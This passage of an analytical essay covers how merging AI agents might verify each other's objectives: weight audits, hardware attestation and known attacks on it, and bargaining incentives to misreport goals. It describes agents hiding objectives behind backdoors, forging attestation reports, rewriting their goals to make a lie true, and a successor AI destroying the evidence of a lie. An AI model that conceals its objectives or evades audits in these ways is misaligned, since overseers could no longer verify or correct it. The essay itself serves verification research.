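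The auditor also has some advantages. Once A hands over a copy of its weights, that copy is fixed, and B can question it any number of times, wiping its memory after each attempt. B can invent new methods after seeing the copy, whereas A had to prepare for them in advance. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of making the copy reveal a hidden objective, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 attempts would succeed. But if A had hidden its objective behind a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and her colleagues describe, each attempt would be so unlikely to succeed that even a million would probably find nothing.

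A future auditor might also be much better than Claude Haiku 4.5 or a team of four people with a few weeks to work. The experiments show that today's methods often fail against fairly simple concealment, but they don't show that a superhuman auditor would fail. However, the agent being audited would also be superhuman, and so far nobody has run an audit in which both sides improve together.

Two agents might do better to avoid this contest by agreeing early to keep their objectives easy to find. They could save copies of themselves from each stage of training, keep complete records of the training data, and let each other inspect both before either had much reason to hide anything. An auditor could then compare a model with its earlier versions instead of starting from a finished network with an unknown history. This would help only if the agents could show that the records were genuine and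 that the saved copies were earlier versions of the system to be merged.

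## What hardware attestation can and cannot prove

Two agents that agree to keep training records and saved copies still have to show each other that these are genuine. Remote attestation, a chip's signed report on the program it is running, can supply part of the evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area in the chip whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 technology leaders in which 18 per cent of organisations were using this hardware in production and another 57 per cent were testing it.

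### How remote attestation works

Suppose A wants to show B that it runs a program S with a particular set of weights. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the general procedure. With small additions, it would work here as follows:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
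2. A loads S into the protected area. The chip calculates a hash of S, a short string that would almost certainly come out different if anyone had changed even one character of the program.
3. S loads A's weights and calculates a hash of those too.
4. B sends a random number, so that A cannot answer with an old report.
5. The chip signs a report containing both hashes and B's number.
6. B checks the signature with the maker's published key and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

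If S is public, B can compute its expected hash. B doesn't need to see the weights, only to know what their hash identifies, such as weights that passed an audit.

Jin and colleagues tried altering the program, the signed report and the answer that came with it, and the check detected all 210 attempts. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish similar facts, but *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes them as orders of magnitude slower.

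### Models that run on graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors, which a protected area in the main processor doesn't cover. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) points out that whoever controls the host machine could still read the weights in the graphics processor's memory. Nvidia's H100 closes this gap by protecting its own memory. The two chips check each other's attestations and communicate through an encrypted channel. B then has to check two reports and trust two makers, for example AMD for the main processor and Nvidia for the graphics processor.

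Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this protection did not extend across several graphics processors, which limited the size of the model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reports that Nvidia advertises its later Blackwell chips as able to protect large clusters at close to normal speed.

An agent's memory and tools also affect its choices, and Forough and colleagues warn that these may lie outside the protected area even when the agent's model runs inside it. If A keeps its long-term memory in an ordinary database, someone could change A's behaviour by editing the database, without changing the hash of its weights.

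### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation directly establishes only one of the four facts B wants to know before merging, namely which program A runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, states that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. Attestation reveals even less about a trained network, because B would learn the hash of the file A runs, and the hash gives no information about the network's objectives.

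Hashes can help B find out whether A changed its objective recently. Suppose A publishes a hash of its weights every month. When merger talks begin, B can check whether the weights on offer match the hash from a year earlier. Harack and colleagues call such a hash a commitment, because it fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. A would also need to include its instructions and memory in the hash, since a change in either could change what it pursues. The check would not catch an agent that had planned a deception for more than a year.

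Hidden resources are harder to rule out. A's report covers one machine, and A could run a second copy of itself on computers it never mentioned. Harack and colleagues suggest using electricity supply records to find undeclared data centres, and a registry to track who owns each AI chip. Neither would reveal a copy of the weights on an offline disk, but that copy could do little without chips to run on.

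Another proposal limits copying by having the hardware that trains a new model encrypt it with keys from both sides before it leaves the machine. Neither side can then read the model without the other's consent. This could stop A from keeping a spare copy, but only if the arrangement began before A's training. It would also fail if someone leaked the weights gradually through the model's ordinary answers.

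### Attesting to an audit

B can learn more about A's objective by combining attestation with an audit. In an ordinary audit, A may have to expose its weights, and if A sees B's questions beforehand, it can train itself to pass. Schnabl and colleagues propose a protocol that avoids both problems. A sends its encrypted weights to a protected machine, and B sends an encrypted audit program and questions. The machine runs the audit in a sealed compartment and releases one overall result. It then signs a report that ties the result to hashes of the weights, the audit program and the questions.

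Any machine that later loads A's weights can compare their hash with the one in the report and stop if the two differ. A jointly built successor could do this before accepting A's network. A would still have reason to read the audit program, though not the questions, because B could write the program to leak part of the weights in its result.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on a small version of Llama 3.1, using protected machines without graphics processors, which Amazon rents out. The costs below are per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

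| | Protected machine | Similar machine, unprotected | Graphics processor, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

Protection roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from the lack of a graphics processor. An audit of 10 million tokens would cost $580 and take one protected machine about 63 days, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using protected graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

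The protected machine also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version. That version answered 51.4 per cent of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, while the full model, running on the graphics processor, answered 58.9 per cent. The protocol can attest that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. If B audited a compressed version, it should insist that the successor use that version too.

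The attestation report also doesn't make the audit better at finding hidden objectives. If the AuditBench audits had run on protected machines, those that missed a planted behaviour would still have produced valid signatures.

Both agents have to trust the hardware's maker, which in this test was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each side can rely on whichever it trusts. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because one broken machine is enough to expose the weights. If three makers' products each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one is broken. Someone could forge every result only if all three were broken, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000.

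### Attesting to a training run

A genuine record of A's training would help B in other ways. Harack and colleagues describe how one state could prove to another how it had trained a model. During training, the hardware produces hashes of the code, data and results, which the other state receives. The developer later brings the originals to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected. A program there checks that the originals match the hashes and comply with the agreed rules, without revealing either state's secrets to the other.

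The hashes could come from protected AI chips or from special network equipment that records everything passing between machines. Leading chips already have the features needed for the first method, but Harack and colleagues leave a detailed study of how much computing it would use to later work. They say it is not yet known how hard it would be to install the network equipment on a large scale, how much it would cost, or how long it would take.

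With such a record, B could more safely rely on audits that compare a model with its base model, because B could confirm that the base model was an earlier stage of the same network. B would also see any retraining shortly before the talks.

Recording has to start before training does, so a training record cannot help with a network that already exists. Agent A could also train five networks, keep a genuine record of each, and show agent B only the one that looked most agreeable. Even a complete record doesn't reveal what objective the training produced, because the developer may not know either.

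### A valid proof and an unsafe answer

Jin and colleagues' system shows how easily someone could read too much into a valid report. Suppose a developer offers a chatbot and claims that a guardrail, a program that screens for harmful or false content, checks every answer. Users cannot see whether it does. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which the chip measures, and then loads the private chatbot into the wrapper. Each answer can come with a signed report showing that it passed through the wrapper.

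One test of hardware attestation used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the messaging service Telegram. Generating and screening answers took 25 to 38 per cent longer in the protected area than on an unprotected machine. Hosting cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18.5 times as much, mainly because the protected area needed a machine with more memory.

A valid report proves that the guardrail ran, but the answer may still be harmful. One guardrail in the tests caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and another caught 81 per cent of false answers. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test it privately until they find harmful answers that get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a valid proof.

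The report also leaves out the chatbot, because the chip measures only the wrapper. If a flaw in the wrapper let the chatbot run commands, the chatbot could bypass the guardrail without changing the wrapper's hash. In these experiments, the agent sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the report covered the program that made the requests but not the model that answered them. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

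An agent could make the same mistakes before a merger. A signed report that A runs S proves little if S then loads a network that nobody measured. A public acceptance test has the same weakness as a public guardrail, since A could train against the test until it passed. Keeping the test questions secret, as Schnabl and colleagues do, makes this much harder.

### Systems for agents that deal with each other

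Engineers have begun to build attestation into systems where AI agents work together. One such system, Bodea and colleagues' Omega, runs many agents on AMD processors and Nvidia H100s. Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be slow. Each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and in a simulation with 10,000 agents, the slowest 1 per cent of requests waited at least 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as with ordinary software containers.

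Omega puts the agents in separate compartments of one protected virtual machine. Messages between agents travel more than ten times faster than they would between separate protected machines, and the system performs about as well as an unprotected one. Its attestation reports cover the model, any later adjustments to it and the other components that influence an agent. It also records what each agent does in a log that nobody can secretly edit.

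Rivals could use a system like Omega as the closed environment for their negotiators, with an agreed policy on what may leave it. But Omega's design depends on a component behaving as expected once it has passed the check. That is a reasonable assumption for known software, but B doubts that it holds for A's network.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for agents that belong to different organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and lists the model, tools and instructions it has approved for them. When an agent sends a request to another organisation, the receiver compares what the agent is running with that list. Across 14 kinds of simulated attack, the system stopped 84 per cent of attacks with all its protections on, up from 43 per cent. It stopped every attempt to swap an agent's model, all of which had succeeded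 without it. The checks added about 174 microseconds to each request.

That delay doesn't include hardware attestation. The test was a simulation in which one program compared the values itself, so no rival could falsify them. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, producing a signed report took more than 500 times as long. The list of approved settings also comes from the agent's own organisation, so B would learn only that A runs what A's owner approved. That protects both agents from outsiders but doesn't protect B if A's owner is dishonest.

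Forough and colleagues reviewed six types of protective hardware and found no established framework that covers an agent from end to end. Unsolved problems include the speed of protected graphics processors with very large models and chains in which A relies on B and B relies on C, since A then needs evidence about C as well. The review assessed the technology against nine security goals, such as keeping inputs secret and detecting outdated reports. None of these goals concerns what an agent is trying to achieve, and the review describes them as intentionally narrower than agent safety.

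### Attacks on the hardware

A signed report can't be trusted if someone else has the signing key or can make the chip sign a false one. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat the protections of current server chips, though all three require physical access to the machine. Intel calls its protected environments SGX and TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Protections defeated | Cost of equipment |
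|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |

Keysight (2025) reports that WireTap and Battering RAM defeated both secrecy and attestation. The €50 figure comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment like theirs at around $170,000.

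Chuang and colleagues obtained an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update, which let them sign false reports about any program. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer while their own ran its workload unprotected. A counterpart with such a key could claim to run any program B wanted to see, and every step of B's check would succeed. To get the key, it would need to break into only one machine, which could be anywhere.

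Intel and AMD did not treat the TEE.fail attack as a failure of their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix. AMD did issue updates for another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack out of scope too. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel ruled out a software update for TEE.fail, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires changes to the processor itself.

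The makers' position makes sense for cloud computing, where a customer mainly wants protection from intruders and dishonest software and can expect the cloud company to guard its buildings. In a merger, the machine might be in A's own building, and A is the party B is checking. Bobble, the company in the trust game, stood to gain $125,000 more by cheating than by cooperating, so the price of this equipment would not have deterred it. A signed report from hardware in A's possession is therefore weak evidence when the stakes are high.

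Some attacks on attestation need only software, so restricting physical access to the hardware doesn't prevent them. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw called Fabricked that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD's attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack that extracts the secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD's server processors.

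Chuang and colleagues report that several projects have responded by checking that the hardware sits in a secure cloud facility, or by preparing to accept only listed processors in places known to be safe. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they guard, in which case B would depend on those organisations as well as the chip.

### Who could make the chip

Even if the building is perfectly guarded, hardware attestation requires trusting the chip's maker, because the maker put the signing key in the chip. If the maker kept a copy of the key, or a government forced it to hand one over, anyone with that copy could forge reports without touching the machine. Two rival agents might not agree to trust any maker, particularly one with ties to either of them.

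Harack and colleagues consider this problem for rival states. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to inspect them all without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either, so taking some apart reveals little about the rest. If state A has doctored one chip in a batch of 1,000, and state B destroys 50 at random to examine them, B has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

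This is also a problem for secure joint construction, because watching technicians install a finished chip would not reveal a flaw inside it. The agents would have to monitor the chip's design and manufacture too. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist this monitoring, because inspectors could learn valuable trade secrets. Agents about to share everything might mind revealing secrets less, but the factory may belong to someone outside the merger.

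One way around the problem is to use chips made with older manufacturing methods, which are simple enough for both sides to inspect or make together. These chips are too slow to run a large model efficiently, but they can monitor the faster chips that do. Harack and colleagues propose putting them in network equipment to record hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. The researchers think this equipment might take only several months of focused work to develop, whereas adding new security features to the AI chips themselves would take years. Alternatively, A, B and a third party could each supply a recording device. Everyone would know if the three records differed, so A and B would not need to find a maker they both trust.

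The recordings would not always reveal what the data means. For example, an untrusted chip could hide a message in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers. Harack and colleagues therefore combine safeguards, including joint inspections, cameras and other sensors, and hardware that must answer a coded challenge every few seconds so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. They add that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching this standard will take years.

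Two agents that set up such a site would already have done much of the work of joint construction. Attestation would then let either of them confirm remotely, at any time, that the successor was still running the agreed program with the audited weights. Agents that relied only on signed reports from each other's machines would avoid most of that work, but they would have to trust the chip-maker and trust each other not to spend $1,000 on cheating.

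## The incentive to misrepresent objectives, and ways to remove it

Two agents would depend less on audits and secure hardware if neither could gain by misstating its objective. But under many rules for combining two objectives, an agent can gain by doing so.

### How a false report pays

Suppose that A and B merge and their successor has 100 units of resources to divide between them. A's utility from x units is √x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before, and B's utility from y units is √y. B also reports a number k, which says how heavily its utility should count, and the successor maximises

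√x + k√y

At the best split, moving a little from one side to the other no longer raises the total, which happens when y = k²x. If B truthfully reports k = 1, each side gets 50 units and a utility of 7.07. If B claims that k = 2, it gets 80 units and A gets 20. B's true utility rises to 8.94 and A's falls to 4.47, so A loses more from the lie than B gains.

A could tell the same lie. If both double their numbers, the split returns to 50/50, but each can then gain by claiming even more. If B claims ten times as much as A, it gets 99 of the 100 units.

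Since behaviour does not reveal the scale of an agent's utility, an audit may be unable to expose this lie. The agents could instead use a bargaining rule that ignores scale, such as the one John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Doubling all of B's utilities doubles every product, so the same split still has the largest one.

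B can gain by lying about its fallback, which is what it would get without a merger. Suppose that A and B can split 100 units if they merge, that each would get 20 otherwise, and that each agent's utility equals the number of units it gets. If x and y are their shares, Nash's rule maximises (x − 20)(y − 20), which gives each agent 50. If B claims a fallback of 40, the rule gives A 20 and B 40 and divides the remaining 40 equally, so B gets 60. If both agents claim 60, no split can meet both claims, and each is left with its real fallback of 20.

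B could also lie about how quickly its utility levels off. If both agents really have square-root utilities and fallbacks of zero, Nash's rule again gives each 50. But if B claims its utility rises in a straight line, the rule gives B about 67.

These lies are easier to check than a lie about scale. A fallback depends partly on factories, weapons and allies, which an inspector can look for. An agent with a square-root utility will turn down some gambles that an agent with a straight-line utility would accept, so B's past choices could reveal a lie about the shape of its utility.

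### Why talking does not solve the problem

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something a receiver needs to know before acting. They found that the sender reveals only a range in which the true value lies, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

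Suppose A must decide how many of 100 units to spend on a joint project. B knows the amount that would be best for A, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, but B always wants A to spend 10 units more than that. If A believed whatever figure B named, B would add 10 to the true one. B can credibly say only whether the true figure is above or below 30. A then spends 65 if it is above and 15 if it is below. When the true figure is exactly 30, B would like A to spend 40, which is midway between 15 and 65, so B has no reason to prefer either message. If B wanted only 5 units more than A, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted 25 more, A would learn nothing.

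Agents dividing resources are in a worse position, because B wants a larger share whatever its true k or fallback is. The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In one of his examples, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less, so they cannot agree.

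The states could avoid this mistake by sharing what they know. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that states gain by misrepresenting their strength and their willingness to fight. A state would make any announcement that led a rival to demand less, whether or not it was true, so the rival learns nothing from it. A state can make an announcement informative by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops. Two agents could send such signals before merging, but they would be spending resources on the kind of contest the merger was supposed to end.

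### What better negotiating rules can achieve

A better procedure cannot always remove the loss. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. It proves that if either valuation might be the higher one, and the possible valuations vary continuously, no unsubsidized procedure that either side may refuse to join can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more.

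The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) illustrates the result with Erika, who might sell a piano to Peter. Each names a price, and if his is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by asking for slightly more than the piano is worth to her. She may lose a sale that would have earned her almost nothing, but she gets a better price if they still trade. Peter has the same reason to offer slightly less than the piano is worth to him.

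Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. If the piano is worth $500 to Erika and $700 to Peter, she asks for about $583, he offers $550, and they miss a trade worth $200. They trade only when his valuation is at least $250 above hers. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure would do better on average. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair still obtain about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

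The theorem does not apply if both sides already know that a deal is worthwhile. If Erika's valuation were certainly below $400 and Peter's certainly above $600, a fixed price of $500 would always work, and neither could gain by lying. Similarly, if two agents know that neither has a fallback above 45, they can agree on a 50/50 split and ignore claims about fallbacks. Lies about fallbacks are therefore most likely to prevent mergers that offer only a modest gain. Even with a fixed split, the successor still has to learn what each agent wants done with its half.

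### Changing goals to match a lie

Ngo raised a harder problem in his exchange with Dai. Suppose two agents are bargaining over a cake, and one says it should get more because it becomes very angry without cake. This may start as a lie, but the agent could then rewrite itself to make it true. Under joint construction, it would show the other side its new program. Even a perfect inspection would find the new objective genuine, and the agent would benefit from having adopted it.

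An agent would normally resist changing its goals because it judges the change by the goals it already has. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when it would make an exception. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goals better, care how others treat it, and have an objective that others can at least partly see. Pretending to have the new goals would serve the old ones even better, but other agents would look for evidence that is hard to fake.

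In one example, two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. An agent that would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80, because the other agent prefers $20 to nothing. But if both agents have given themselves this preference, neither gets anything.

Better verification deters an agent from lying about its present objective, but it also makes a deliberately adopted objective more convincing. If nobody could verify the objective of the agent that demands $80, others would have little reason to believe it would hold to that demand.

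Adopting a new goal can put the old one at risk. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips forming an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To gain each other's trust, both change their goals to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new goals the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they will lose. The first AI has accepted both changes voluntarily and now opposes what it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by adding a rule against any further change that would be a loss by its original goals.

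A more cunning agent could change its goals temporarily and hide a program that would later change them back. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to suspect this, which makes even a sincere change less useful for winning trust.

### Proving an unfair commitment first

Participants in an online discussion of AIs that can prove their source code to each other identified a related danger. An agent could commit itself to a deal that greatly favours it, then prove that commitment before the other agent has committed to anything. For example, if the first agent will accept no less than 99 of 100 units, the other can take 1 unit or get nothing.

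One participant objected that committing to an unfair demand works only against agents that give in. If an agent is known to reject unfair deals, even when that leaves it worse off, nobody gains by making such a commitment against it. But every agent would like others to believe it rejects unfair deals, so an agent would have to prove that it would refuse. Two agents that commit to unfair demands against each other may also end up with nothing.

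Another answer is to require both sides' consent before either can prove what program it runs. Each side would give a trusted device a copy of the program that one of them claims to run. The device would confirm the program only if the copies matched each other and the program actually running. An agent that expected an unfair commitment could then refuse to take part. A critic pointed out that one side could be absent when the confirmation arrived, leaving the two with different beliefs about whether they had a deal. The proposer suggested a long exchange of random messages, which an agent could exploit only by guessing exactly when to cut the connection, but thought that joint construction might avoid the problem.

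Even when agents consent to a proof, they still have to decide which demands are unfair. Miller and colleagues note that it is hard to distinguish an agent that insists on $80 from a café that refuses to sell a latte for less than $3.95. An agent that refused every firm demand would miss many good deals.

### Using the objective an agent had before

Dai's suggestion to use training records was a reply to Ngo's cake example. The successor would use the objective the records pointed to, even if an inspection correctly showed that the agent now had a different one. An agent that gave itself a craving for cake during the talks would gain nothing from it.

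Ngo's doubts about detecting deception between equals apply here too, and even attested training records would not show what objective the training produced.

Even with a reliable history, the agents must still decide which date counts. An agent that expected to merge in five years could change its goals now, before the period covered by the records a later auditor would examine. Its developers could also train it to bargain greedily from the start, and the records would then correctly show that greed was part of its original objective. Dai's rule works best if the agents choose a date before anyone has begun preparing to bargain.

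Some changes of goal are also sincere. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and concludes that heaven does not exist. If the successor used the goal from that AI's training, it would pursue something the AI had abandoned. The agents would need a way to accept sincere changes without accepting convenient ones, and they might disagree about which changes were sincere.

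### Revealing information only in exchange for a commitment

An agent that can prove its claims has some reason to volunteer the proof, because others may take silence as a bad sign. But the proof can expose more than the agent wants to reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the rival could then attack. So the country refuses the inspection, and the two may go to war even though both would prefer a settlement.

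DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side use a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program is committed to the agreed deal. The rival could then learn about the army only by committing not to attack its weak point. They prove that such programs can support any efficient deal that gives each side at least as much as it could expect if the other tried to punish it.

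The proof assumes that agents can withhold information but cannot disclose anything false. That assumption is plausible for the size of an army, but much less plausible for a trained network's objective. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that independently trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

### Checking only some claims

Agents that can check claims at a cost do not have to check all of them. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two people who share a risky income that only one of them can see. They agree beforehand which reports will lead to a check. The payment has to be the same for every report that isn't checked, because otherwise the person with the income would report whichever unchecked amount made the payment smallest. The best contract of this kind resembles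 an ordinary loan, in which a firm pays its lender a fixed amount and the lender examines the firm's accounts only if the firm says it cannot pay.

Two merging agents could discourage false claims about fallbacks by making the claimant pay for a check. Suppose that most agents have a fallback of 20, one in ten has a fallback of 40, and a check costs 4. The successor splits the 100 units equally unless B claims the higher fallback. If B makes that claim, it pays for a check and gets 60 if the claim is true or 50 if it is false. After the fee, an honest claimant has 56, more than the 50 it would get without the claim, while a liar has only 46. Only agents with the higher fallback therefore make the claim, so the average cost of checking B falls from 4 to 0.4.

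This works because the check in Townsend's model is always accurate. If it missed half of all lies, a liar would expect 55 before the fee and 51 after it, so an agent would gain by lying.

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study the problem without payments. Someone has a single good to give to one of several agents and wants it to go where it will be most useful, but every agent wants it. The best procedure names one favoured agent and a threshold. If nobody else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, reaches the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good and nobody is checked. Otherwise, the agent with the highest claim after this deduction is checked, and gets the good only if the claim is true.

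For example, a group of merging agents might use this procedure to decide whose design the successor will use for its first factory. Suppose a check costs 10, the threshold is 50 and A is the favoured agent. If B and C both claim their designs are worth less than 60 to the group, the successor uses A's design without checking. If B claims 75, C claims 55 and A claims 70, the agents check B. B gains nothing by exaggerating, because a false claim high enough to win would be checked and would fail.

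Ben-Porath and colleagues also show that an agent that is costly to check is more likely to be the favoured one. Their model takes these costs as given, but an agent that could influence its own cost might try to become the favourite by making itself harder to read. Agents that wanted to encourage openness would have to give up some of the savings from this procedure.

### Deposits and random audits

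Townsend found that checking reports at random can be better than always checking the same ones. If the agents also put resources in escrow until the checks are over, even infrequent checks can make lying unprofitable.

Suppose that a lie would gain B 10 units, and that B would forfeit a deposit of 50 if caught. Let p be the probability of an audit and d the detection rate. B does at least as well by being honest when

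(1 − p·d) × 10 ≤ p·d × 50

This requires p·d to be at least 1/6. A larger deposit allows the agents to audit less often or to use a weaker audit:

| Detection rate | Audits needed with a deposit of 50 | Audits needed with a deposit of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.5% of the time | 5.3% of the time |
| 50% | 33% of the time | 9.5% of the time |
| 20% | 83% of the time | 24% of the time |
| 10% | cannot deter the lie | 48% of the time |

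If honest agents never fail an audit, a large deposit can therefore make up for a poor audit, which is encouraging for agents built on trained networks. But audits can wrongly accuse honest agents. If the audit catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest agents, a deposit of 50 requires audits about 20 per cent of the time, and an honest agent loses about 1 unit on average. If it catches 50 per cent and wrongly accuses 40 per cent, the agents must audit every time, and an honest agent loses 20 units on average. Many honest agents would then refuse to merge, and a larger deposit would increase their losses.

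The agents also have to carry out the audits they promised. As in the trust game, an agent confident of its counterpart's honesty would have an incentive to skip them. A jointly built machine could therefore choose the audits at random and hold the deposits. It should not give a forfeited deposit to the accuser, because the accuser would then gain from a false accusation.

### Penalties after a complete merger

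Forfeiture is hardest to arrange when the agents hand over everything. Once B has transferred its resources and shut down, it has nothing left to forfeit, and a damaged reputation would not matter to it. Miller and colleagues argue that reputation may be a weak deterrent even for agents that continue to exist, since an agent that can rewrite itself could win back trust by visibly adopting more honest goals.

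Before the merger, B still cares what the successor will do, so the agents could penalize a lie by having the successor do less for B's objective. They could program the successor to reduce B's bargaining share if it later discovers that B lied, or to keep 50 units in reserve and spend them on B's objective only after ten years of clean audits. Neither side would benefit from the reserved units in the meantime.

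The successor might undermine this arrangement. If it only maximises a·U1 + (1 − a)·U2, and U2 is the false objective that B supplied, then devoting fewer resources to U2 may lower its score. It would have a reason not to discover the lie, and perhaps to destroy the saved copy of B's network that could reveal it. The agents would have to have a separate machine control the audits and the reserve, or make accurate audits part of the successor's objective.

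The possible gain from lying may also be too large for any deposit an agent could make to deter it. In the first example, B's false claim raised its share from 50 units to 80. If B could forfeit no more than its honest share of 50, the probability of an audit times the detection rate would have to be at least 37.5 per cent to deter the lie. If that product were only 1/6, B would need to deposit 150 units, more than the two agents own together.

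The economics paper *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) examines a similar limit in competitions for a prize, where the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many competitors, the best procedure shortlists everyone above a threshold value and some of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. A competitor with a low value may then win honestly, so it has less to gain by lying, but the prize sometimes goes to someone who will make poor use of it. Merging agents could likewise reduce the incentive to lie by making the successor's division of resources depend less on what each agent reports, but the successor would then serve honest agents less well.

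Alternatively, the agents could finish their audits before the final transfer, while B still exists and still values a deposit. This would deter only lies that an audit could uncover by then. It would also not punish an agent whose goals had really changed, unless the agents had agreed beforehand which earlier objective would count.
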